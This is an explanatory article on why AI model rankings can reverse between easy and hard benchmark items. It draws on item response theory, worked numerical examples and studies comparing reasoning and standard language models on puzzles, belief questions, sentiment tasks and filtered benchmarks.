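# When AI model rankings reverse between easy and hard tests

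## What it means for a ranking to reverse

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. They rank the models by score. The ranking reverses when one model does better on the easy questions and another does better on the hard ones. Reversals matter most to people who want to use results at one level of difficulty to draw conclusions about another.

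### Items, scores and success curves

Much of the vocabulary comes from educational testing. An item is one question or task in a test, and the US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* uses the word just as broadly. In AI testing, an item can be a one-line multiple-choice question or an hour of work. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 250 long items. Each is a software repository in which the researchers planted security holes, and the agent has up to an hour to find and repair them.

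A model normally gets each item either right or wrong. Its score is the percentage of items it gets right or, when it attempts each item several times, the percentage of attempts that succeed. Every agent in CWE-bench made four attempts at each item, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.1% means that 671 of its 1,000 attempts succeeded. A ranking lists models in order of score. In the terms of Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, a place on a leaderboard is ordinal, meaning that it shows which models scored higher than others but not by how much.

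Choosing a scale for item difficulty requires care, but two levels, easy and hard, are enough to define a reversal.

A model's success curve gives its probability of success at each level of difficulty, and it should fall as difficulty rises. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) called it the "agent characteristic curve", after the person characteristic curve of human testing. It described the expected shape, in which very able systems do well on easy problems and start to decline at a higher difficulty than less able ones. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses the same name for the curves of twelve language models, which do fall as difficulty rises. An "item characteristic curve" is a different plot, which shows how the chance of a right answer on a single item changes with the ability of the test taker.

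One model can have several success curves, because items can be hard in several ways. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) plots 18 for a single model, one for each kind of demand an item can make.

A reversal occurs when model A has the higher expected score on easy items and model B has the higher expected score on hard items, so their success curves cross somewhere in between. A model's expected score is the average it would reach over very many items of a given difficulty, and one run of one test only estimates it.

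### A worked example

Suppose model A has an expected score of 90% on easy items and 20% on hard ones, while model B has expected scores of 84% and 35%. A leads by 6 points on easy items and B leads by 15 on hard items, so their curves of expected score against difficulty cross, and the reversal is not due to noise.

On a test with both easy and hard items, which model scores higher depends on the difficulty mix, the share of items at each difficulty level. For example, if model A scores 90 on easy items and 20 on hard ones, and model B scores 84 and 35, then on a test with 80% easy items A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76.0 and B scores 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 35 = 74.2.

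| Share of easy items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0 | 84.0 | A by 6.0 |
| 80% | 76.0 | 74.2 | A by 1.8 |
| about 71% | 70.0 | 70.0 | tie |
| 50% | 55.0 | 59.5 | B by 4.5 |
| 0% | 20.0 | 35.0 | B by 15.0 |

The models tie when A's advantage on the easy items offsets B's advantage on the hard ones. If w is the easy share, then 6w = 15(1 − w), so w = 15/21, or about 71%. Below that share B leads, even though only the test changes from row to row.

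Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write a model's success curve as s(z), where z is difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark score is then the average of s(z) over the difficulties of the benchmark's items. The score therefore depends on both the model's curve and how the items are distributed across difficulty.

They also prove a limit on how much a new mix of difficulties can change the gap between two models' total scores. Let L be the steepest rate at which the gap between the models' scores changes along the difficulty scale, and let W be the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. The gap in total scores changes by at most L × W, so a lead larger than that cannot reverse.

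The example reaches this limit exactly. Suppose easy items are at 0 on the difficulty scale, hard items are at 1, and the gap changes evenly between them. The gap goes from 6 points in A's favour to 15 in B's, so L is 21. Going from 80% easy items to 50% moves 30% of the items from 0 to 1, so W is 0.3. The product is 6.3 points, which equals the change from A leading by 1.8 to B leading by 4.5.

### Patterns that resemble a reversal

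A shrinking gap is probably the most common pattern that looks like a reversal but isn't one. Suppose A solved 90% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, while B solved 84% and 19%. A's lead would fall from 6 points to 1, and a chart might make B appear to be catching up. But A would still lead at both levels, and no mix of those items could put B ahead.

The leader can also change by chance. On the 100 public CWE-bench items, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 67.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.2%. On the 150 items that the team held back, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first at 67.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.2%. Gemini's lead on the public items was only two successful attempts out of 400, and the ability estimates for the top four agents have overlapping intervals, so the switch is weak evidence of a real difference between the agents.

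Such switches are especially likely in a near tie, where two models' full-test scores differ by no more than one percentage point. This cut-off comes from *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder just meet it, with scores of 67.1% and 66.1% on all 250 items.

A lead that holds up over many repeat runs on the same questions may still not carry over to new ones. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Some pairs of language models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

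If both models took the same items and two tests differ only in their difficulty mix, a change in the models' expected order implies that their curves cross, because a model that leads at every difficulty leads under every mix. Without those conditions, a change in overall rank is weaker evidence of a crossing. Curves can also cross without the overall rank changing. In the worked example they cross, but A stays ahead on any test with more than 71% easy items, so someone who saw only such tests would have no reason to suspect a reversal.

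If two models took different mixes of easy and hard questions, their totals are not comparable. In the earlier pair whose gap shrank without reversing, A scored 90% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, while B scored 84% and 19%. On a test that is half easy, A would score 55.0%. On a test that is 80% easy, B would score 71.0%. B's total would be 16 points higher even though B is weaker at both levels.

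Rankings can also reverse between topics, for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter language models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deductions about three objects.

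In a second pair, two variants of Mistral 7B, the ranking reverses within a single task depending on which option is correct. One variant leads by roughly 30 percentage points when the answer is A, and the other leads by roughly 35 when it is C. If a test's hard items had C as the answer more often than its easy items, this difference would look like an effect of difficulty.

### The Rasch model

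Item response theory offers a way to put AI models and items on one scale. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review it as a family of statistical models for analysing how people answer sets of items. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test taker (here an AI model) one number, its ability, and each item one number, its difficulty:

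P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability that the AI model gets the item right. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) or about 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and about 27% when it is one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted this model to their eleven agents, which fell into three tiers. On the item of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top tier, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the bottom tier. Under the model's formula, these chances correspond to abilities about 1.2 units above the item's difficulty for the top tier, about 0.4 above for the middle tier and about 0.3 below for the bottom tier.

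The same formula gives the three agents chances of about 31%, 17% and 9% on an item two units harder than the median item, and about 96%, 92% and 84% on one two units easier. The gap between the top and bottom agents is 35 percentage points on the median item, 22 on the harder one and 12 on the easier one, so it can shrink considerably even when their abilities stay the same. The order is the same on every item because higher ability always gives a higher P.

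### Why evaluators care about the order

Evaluators cannot always test every model on every item. They often have full results for model A but only partial results for model B, and have to infer the rest. If B ranks below A on the tasks given to both, and A mostly fails the hard tasks, they may conclude that B will mostly fail them too. This conclusion follows only if B also ranks below A on the hard tasks.

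In the worked example, an evaluator with the 80%-easy test sees B 1.8 points behind A, knows that A solves 20% of hard items, and would reasonably guess that B solves no more than that, but B solves 35%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, lists deploying a model and certifying a system as safe among the decisions that rest on scores. In safety certification, underestimating what a model can do on hard tasks could be a serious mistake.

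Anyone checking an apparent reversal should first settle the difficulty scale and the mix of items, then test whether chance could explain the pattern. They should then look for wrong answer keys and for ceilings and floors, where models solve nearly everything or nearly nothing. The next steps are to fit an item response model and test whether the easy and hard items measure the same ability. Finally, they should check run conditions, such as token limits, tools and the number of attempts.

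## Reversals reported on tasks of graded difficulty

In the cleanest test for a reversal, researchers make one task harder in steps and keep everything else the same. Most reported cases compare standard language models, which start answering immediately, with reasoning models, which first write out their working, often in thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

### Puzzles of rising size

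The best-known case comes from a June 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. *The Illusion of Thinking* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

In the initial mathematics tests, reasoning and standard models given equal numbers of tokens did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models scored higher on the 2024 AIME, a US school competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. The widening gap could mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that the models had seen more of the older problems in training. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

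The team therefore turned to four puzzles whose size they could set. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The others were Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of checkers), River Crossing (ferrying pairs of people under rules about who may be left with whom) and Blocks World (restacking blocks). Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the moves, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

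Shojaee and colleagues report that standard models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models were more accurate on medium puzzles. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both, though this happened at larger sizes for the reasoning models. The pattern also appeared when both models in a pair had the same total number of tokens, which let the standard model make more attempts.

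The paper shows most of its accuracies as graphs, so few exact scores are available. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts at eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. The standard models' lead on small puzzles is the weakest part of the evidence for a reversal, because its exact size is unpublished. With 25 attempts, each success adds 4 percentage points, so a small lead could come from just one or two attempts.

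### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. At its estimate of 10 tokens per move, a model that writes its list of moves once needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, which is within the limit, and 82,000 for 13, which exceeds it. If the model rewrites the whole list after every move, it needs about 20,000 tokens for six disks and 81,000 for seven. The prompt asked models to include the complete list whenever they explored a possible solution, so the true requirement probably lay between these extremes.

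Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models made errors long before they reached their output limit. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which requires 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. The researchers also dropped all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still began to fail at about eight disks, so output limits cannot be the whole explanation.

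The second objection was right. Under the rules of River Crossing, a boat that holds three people can get at most five pairs across, so no model could have solved the puzzles with larger groups in the original experiment. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing for 100 pairs with a boat that held four. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that the hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the boat's capacity stays the same.

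Both objections concern the large puzzles, where both kinds of model score close to zero. The reported reversal in ranking occurs between the small and medium puzzles, so this dispute does little to strengthen or weaken the evidence for it.

### Newer models, and why scores collapse

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported results for six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 Pro had the highest overall pass rate, at about 80%, and Gemini 3 Pro passed over 70% of the time. Performance fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty. All six models date from 2025, so these results don't show where the strongest models of late 2026 would fail.

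The leader changed from puzzle to puzzle. Every model solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4, where GPT-5 Pro collapsed. Every model solved the first three levels of Rubik's Cube, but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6. Within each puzzle, the models tied on the easiest levels and then separated, so no model lost an early lead. The results look like reversals if they are compared with the overall ranking. The study also had no standard models, so it could not test the crossing that Apple reported.

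Utsho and colleagues give a formula for the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes a puzzle of L moves with probability of about pᴸ. When p is 0.99, the probability is 73% for five disks and 8% for eight. It drops steeply even if the model is no worse at later moves, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

This formula cannot produce a crossing, because the model with the higher p leads at every size. For a crossing to occur, the models must also differ in a second way. Shojaee and colleagues describe a possible second difference. On small puzzles, reasoning models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. Suppose a reasoning model has a p of 0.999 but spoils 10% of its answers this way at every puzzle size, while a standard model has a p of 0.99 and spoils none.

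| Disks | Moves | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 89% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 87% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 70% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 1% |

These invented numbers reproduce all three regimes, but real models are less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks, which would be unlikely if p were constant.

### Questions about what other people believe

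A clearer reversal, with published scores, goes in the opposite direction. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on HiToM, a set of stories in which characters move objects and leave the room. An order 0 question asks where an object really is. An order 1 question asks where one character thinks it is, and each further order adds another layer of belief about belief, up to order 4. Each order has 240 questions.

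| Order | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 97.9% | R1 by 0.9 |
| 1 | 76.2% | 65.0% | R1 by 11.2 |
| 2 | 50.8% | 60.0% | V3 by 9.2 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 63.3% | V3 by 34.1 |
| 4 | 19.6% | 60.8% | V3 by 41.2 |

R1 answered 27 more questions correctly than V3 at order 1 and 99 fewer at order 4. Neither gap looks like chance. The 2,048-token output cap may have cut R1 off before it could answer, so the main doubt is about what caused the reversal.

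The multiple-choice format also affected R1's overall score, which rose from 54.9% to 69.1% when Gong and colleagues removed the answer options. V3 had scored 69.4% with the options. V3 did about as well at order 4 as at order 2, so a higher order does not seem to mean a harder question, at least for that model.

Only some of the other pairs in the same test reversed. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini led the standard GPT-4o by 4 points at order 1 and trailed it by 13 at order 4. But OpenAI's larger reasoning model, o3, beat GPT-4o at every order, and Qwen3-32B did better at every order with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Whatever caused R1's fall does not affect all reasoning models equally.

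### Sentiment with two, five and 27 classes

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, asked models to label the feeling in a text. The easiest task was to label film reviews positive or negative. The next was to sort Amazon product reviews into five grades, and the hardest was to label social media posts using 27 emotions. Of the 12 pairs of models, five compared a model trained for reasoning with its base model, and seven compared one model with its thinking mode on and off. Every pair did all three tasks, with 0 to 50 worked examples in the prompt. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases.

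On average, the standard versions led by 4.8 points with two classes and 3.6 with five, but trailed by 2.0 with 27. These averages suggest a reversal, but the gaps varied widely. Huang and Wang give the two-class gap as 4.8 ± 6.3, so the variation exceeds the gap itself. They give the 27-class gap as 2.0 ± 1.0, but without worked examples, individual gaps on that task ranged from 6.9 points against reasoning to 16.0 in its favour. The ±1.0 probably describes how much the average changed with the number of examples.

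A few bad runs also seem to explain the two-class result, where standard versions average 91.5 and reasoning versions 86.7. The paper's tables give scores for prompts with no examples and for prompts with the number of examples that worked best for each model. Nearly all of these scores are above 92, higher than either average. The exception is DeepSeek-R1, which scored 78.0 without examples, compared with 97.9 for V3. With the best number of examples, both scored 99.3.

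Averaging the published gaps separately for the two kinds of pair gives a different picture. A plus sign means that the reasoning version led.

| Comparison | 2 classes | 5 classes | 27 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-trained vs base, no examples | −5.9 | −7.6 | −2.2 |
| Thinking on vs off, no examples | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Reasoning-trained vs base, best number of examples | −1.3 | −5.2 | +2.0 |
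| Thinking on vs off, best number of examples | −0.3 | −3.0 | +3.4 |

Without examples, neither kind of pair reverses. Models trained for reasoning score below their counterparts at all three levels, while thinking mode helps slightly at the first two and more at the third. Pooling all 12 pairs gives gaps of −2.2, −2.9 and +1.6, but this reversal comes from mixing two groups that behave differently. With the best number of examples, both groups reverse, though the gaps at two classes are very small.

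In three of the four rows, reasoning does worst with five classes, so its value does not rise steadily with the number of classes. The tasks also differ in subject and writing style, and any of these differences could affect the results. Huang and Wang argue that subject matter is unlikely to be the main cause because the trend holds across all seven model families, but their figures are too uneven to support this argument strongly.

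### BIG-Bench Hard and its harder replacement

Another way to raise difficulty is to rebuild a whole benchmark. By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaces each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. For example, instead of putting adjectives in their normal English order, models have to work out the order in an invented variant of English.

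The published results do not establish a reversal between these two benchmarks. Kazemi and colleagues report scores for 12 models on the new benchmark, but for the old one they cite only that the latest models as a group score above 90%. Determining whether any two models changed places would require scores for the same models on both versions, under the same run conditions.

The models' ranking within the new benchmark depends on how the task scores are averaged. The main score is a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when a model scores very low on individual tasks. The team adds 1 to each task score, averages the reciprocals and inverts the result. They also ran most of the models on a sample of 460 questions and reported the plain percentage correct.

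| Model | Full benchmark, harmonic mean | 460-question sample, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 44.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.8 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 8.0 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.8 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.9 | 17.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth in one column and second in the other because of the scoring rule, not difficulty. On the full benchmark, too, it answers a higher percentage of questions correctly than every standard model. Its harmonic mean is low mostly because it scored zero on two of the 23 tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash got only four of 400 answers right on the same two tasks (1.5% and 0.5%). Four more right answers on those tasks would have raised R1's harmonic mean from 6.8 to about 9.5.

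Even a matched comparison of the two benchmarks would need care. Kazemi and colleagues kept making each task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on it. This would tend to lower those two models in the ranking, and the team acknowledges that a fair comparison with other models may not be possible. The new questions are also about six times as long as the old ones, so a model that handles long texts badly could drop in the ranking for that reason alone.

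### When larger models did worse on hard questions

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied 56 models of different sizes on tasks where scores stayed flat as models grew and then suddenly rose. One was MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted each group's score against the computing power used to train the models.

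A model's score on each question was −(1 − p)², where p is the probability it gave to the right option. A model that gives four options equal probability scores −0.56, and one that puts all its probability on a wrong option scores −1.

On easy questions, larger models did better, then somewhat worse, then better again. On hard questions, they did worse before they did better, which gives a U-shaped curve. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out, so overall performance barely changed until both groups began to improve. Among the smaller models, a larger one could therefore do better on the easy questions but worse on the hard ones.

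One hard question shows how a model can get worse as it grows. The question was which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models assigned an average probability of 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't contain "doesn't". A model that processes most of the sentence correctly but misses the negation will do worse than random guessing.

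The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions makes their result less striking. They measured difficulty by the scores of the same smaller models whose early trends they then plotted. The weakest models guess almost evenly among the options, so they start near −0.56 on every question. As models improve, they start to favour particular options. Sorting by their average score puts questions where they favour the right option in the easy groups and questions where they favour a wrong one in the hard groups. Some of the early divergence would therefore appear whatever the questions were like. Measuring difficulty with a separate set of models would have avoided this.

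The later recovery on hard questions is harder to explain away. Beyond the turning point, larger models improved on both easy and hard questions, so the pattern is now mostly historical.

### Which curves cross

The ranking of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 clearly reverses between the easier and harder belief questions, and each model has a substantial lead at one end, though the output cap may be the reason. Wu and Lo's smaller models also change rank, partly because of how the questions were sorted. Apple's puzzles probably show a reversal too, but the lead on small puzzles is too poorly documented to be sure.

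The sentiment results are mixed. Without worked examples, as the number of classes rises from two to 27, the gap between reasoning-trained models and their base models only narrows, while the gap between thinking on and off widens. Both average gaps change sign when each model gets its best number of examples. In the nine-puzzle study, the models start out tied and their scores diverge as difficulty rises. The BIG-Bench results don't settle whether rankings reverse.

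## Choosing a difficulty scale and a mix of items

Anyone checking a ranking reversal first has to decide what "harder" means. An item might count as harder because people take longer over it or fail it more often, because it is larger by some built-in measure (such as the number of disks in a puzzle), because more AI models fail it, or because a Rasch model fitted to many AI models' results gives it a higher difficulty. These scales often order items differently, so two models can swap places on one scale and keep their order on another.

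### Difficulty for people

Human difficulty is the natural choice for judging what work a model could take over. The evaluation group METR, for example, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. These times are expensive to collect, so many datasets use stand-ins such as school grade, expert ratings or the length of the answer.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared such stand-ins with how difficult items are for models. It fitted a Rasch model to each of six datasets, using public leaderboard results for more than 4,000 models on each. It then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the items in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

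| Stand-in for human difficulty | Dataset | Correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH (competition problems) | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | −0.28 |

The top two figures are the highest in the study, and most of the others are close to zero. The choice of stand-in for difficulty matters even within one dataset. On MATH, items with longer answers tend to be harder for models, but items with more reasoning steps do not.

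None of these stand-ins measures how often people fail, so the low correlations could mean only that the stand-ins are poor. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) uses better human data, from the Putnam university mathematics competition. Difficulty scores assigned by people strongly tracked how well competitors did but aligned poorly with measurements from language models' solutions, which suggests that what is difficult for people really does differ from what is difficult for models.

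Difficulty labels based on people may also stay accurate longer than labels based on models. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple formulas to predict an item's difficulty from a model's internal activity. The best predictions correlated at 0.88 with difficulty for people on one set of competition problems, but at only 0.58 with difficulty for models on GSM8K. As one small model improved during training, the formula for human difficulty became more accurate and the one for model difficulty became less so. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that labels derived from models go out of date as models improve. The evidence is modest, because the two kinds of label cover different problems, and GSM8K's difficulty may be harder to predict whether the labels come from people or models.

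### Size and other built-in measures

Problem size is easy to measure and doesn't depend on which model is tested. But it can be a misleading measure of difficulty, as the number of pairs was in River Crossing when the boat's capacity varied.

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tried a more sophisticated measure of difficulty, the effort that a conventional program needs. Each item was a logical formula, and the model had to say whether any combination of true and false values could satisfy it. Verma compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas, called ladder and expander after their underlying graphs. They look similar in size and density, but proving that an expander formula has no solution takes far more work. The program hit 3.3 times as many dead ends on expander formulas as on ladder formulas at the smallest size, and 51 times as many at the largest.

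Three language models then tried 60 formulas from each family.

| Model | Ladder (easier for the program) | Expander (harder for the program) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 4 | 22% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 30% |

Sorting these results by the program's effort produces a large reversal, with Llama 4 last on the easy formulas and first on the hard ones. But Llama 4 did much better on the "hard" formulas than on the "easy" ones, so the program's effort doesn't measure difficulty for that model. Averaged over all three models, the two families were about equally hard.

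One limit of the test is that the models tried only the smaller formulas, where the program's own gap was narrower. Another is that the right answer was always "unsatisfiable", so a model's preference for one answer would affect its score. In a separate set of random formulas, Llama 4 got every satisfiable one right and every unsatisfiable one wrong.

Superficial features mattered too. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to about 7% when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the order of five other formulas, which leaves the logic unchanged.

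With any scale, it is worth checking that both models' scores fall as difficulty rises. If one model's score rises instead, the rankings may reverse only because the scale is wrong for that model.

### Difficulty for models

The share of models that fail an item is the simplest measure of its difficulty for models. If every model has taken every item, a basic Rasch fit puts the items in the same order, because an item's estimated difficulty then depends only on how many correct answers it received. The fit changes the spacing between items, which matters for plotting success curves.

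The Rasch model is more useful when different AI models take different items. Suppose a group of strong models takes item X, a group of weak models takes item Y, and half of each group solves its item. Both items have a failure rate of 50%, but if the strong models have an ability of 1 and the weak ones an ability of −1, the Rasch model gives X a difficulty of 1 and Y a difficulty of −1.

Difficulty estimated this way carries over reasonably well to new models. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten groups by Rasch difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate difficulty. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. Sun and colleagues used only 12 models for most of their benchmarks, but leaving out any one of them changed the estimates little, with correlations to the original difficulties of at least 0.91.

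Changing the whole range of models used to estimate difficulty has a larger effect. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty separately with small, medium and large models. 58% of the questions looked overly easy when only the large models were used, while more than 30% looked impossible with either the small or the medium group alone. The models that set the scale should therefore cover at least as wide a range of abilities as the models being compared.

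Even repeated failure can overstate an item's difficulty. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, studied mathematics problems that a model never solved in repeated attempts, and recovered some of the right answers by making small changes to the model's internal activity. Those problems were closer to the model's reach than a score of zero implies, although the unmodified model might never solve them in ordinary use.

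### How sorting can create a reversal

If a difficulty scale is based on one model's results, two equally good models can swap ranks between easy and hard items. Suppose models A and B each solve a random half of 1,000 items, and an item counts as hard if A failed it. A then scores 100% on the easy items and 0% on the hard ones, while B scores about 50% on both.

| Items | Number | Model A | Model B |
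|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (A solved them) | 500 | 100% | about 50% |
| Hard (A failed them) | 500 | 0% | about 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

A leads by about 50 points on the easy items and B leads by about 50 on the hard ones. If "hard" meant "failed by B", A would lead on the hard items and B on the easy ones.

Using more models weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose ten models of this kind set the difficulty, and A is one of them but B isn't. On items that exactly three of the ten solved, A's expected score is 30%, while B's is still 50%. The safest remedy is to sort the items using neither A nor B.

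Another remedy is to sort the items by one run and score a separate run, but this only removes luck that varies between runs. If A has a 50% chance on every item in every run, its second run will score about 50% on the "hard" items and the reversal will disappear. But if A always answers the same 500 items correctly and always fails the others, it will score 0% again, so only sorting by other models' results deals with both cases.

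*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same principle to choosing the best model on a leaderboard. The top scorer has often been lucky, so the study picks the top model using half of the tasks and measures it on the other half, over 200 random splits. Someone sorting items by difficulty has to split the models or the runs instead of the tasks, because each item needs both a difficulty and a score.

### Humanity's Last Exam and other filtered tests

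Some benchmarks keep only items that particular models fail. The best known is the set of 2,500 academic questions introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Before submission, each question went to leading language models, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered it correctly. The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that models were scoring above 90% on popular tests, which left little room to measure further progress.

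According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Experts then reduced these to 2,500. Testing against the models therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the attempts before expert review.

The University of Sydney (2026) reported that at launch in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. These scores are hard to interpret for any model that was used to filter the questions. Such a model had already failed every question that was kept, so it could score above zero only by answering differently on another attempt. Its score is weak evidence of how it would do on equally advanced questions chosen without it.

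Suppose a model used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam beats a later model on an ordinary test but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam. The filter alone could have produced that reversal. Comparing two models released after the filtering is fairer, unless one of them is closely related to a model used in the filter.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effect of filtering directly. They filtered each of four language datasets with 18 models in turn. For each filtering model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the items and removed the items that most of the classifiers got right. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

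Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter, even leaving out cases where the filter was based on the model being tested. Models did much worse when they shared a base model with the filter.

Bias doesn't explain all of these changes. On two of the datasets, strong filters squeezed the scores into a range of about ten points, so a few answers could change a model's rank. On the other two, the stronger models still tended to score higher. Filtering also favoured items that human annotators disagreed on, which are more likely to have doubtful answers. The models are old and small by current standards, but the statistical problem is the same for new ones.

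A filter based on one model can fail for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined multiple-choice legal questions that some models could answer from the options alone. The researchers filtered the items until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% this way. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without seeing the questions. Some of that gap may reflect GPT-5.6's greater ability, but the filter clearly hadn't removed the clues in the options.

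### Choosing the difficulty mix

After placing the items on a scale, the evaluator has to decide how much each level of difficulty should count. Ideally the mix matches the intended use. A company choosing a model for routine customer questions needs mostly easy items, while an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities may care mainly about the hard ones.

Sun and colleagues recommend spreading the items evenly along the difficulty scale when nobody knows which difficulties matter. Suppose one model leads by an average of five points across the scale, but the lead could be concentrated anywhere. An evenly spread test shows a five-point lead wherever it is concentrated, whereas an uneven test can show a smaller one if the lead is concentrated where the test has too few items.

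A benchmark must rank two models in the same order as the target mix if their gap under the target mix is larger than L × W, where L is how fast the gap changes with difficulty and W is how far apart the benchmark's mix and the target mix are.

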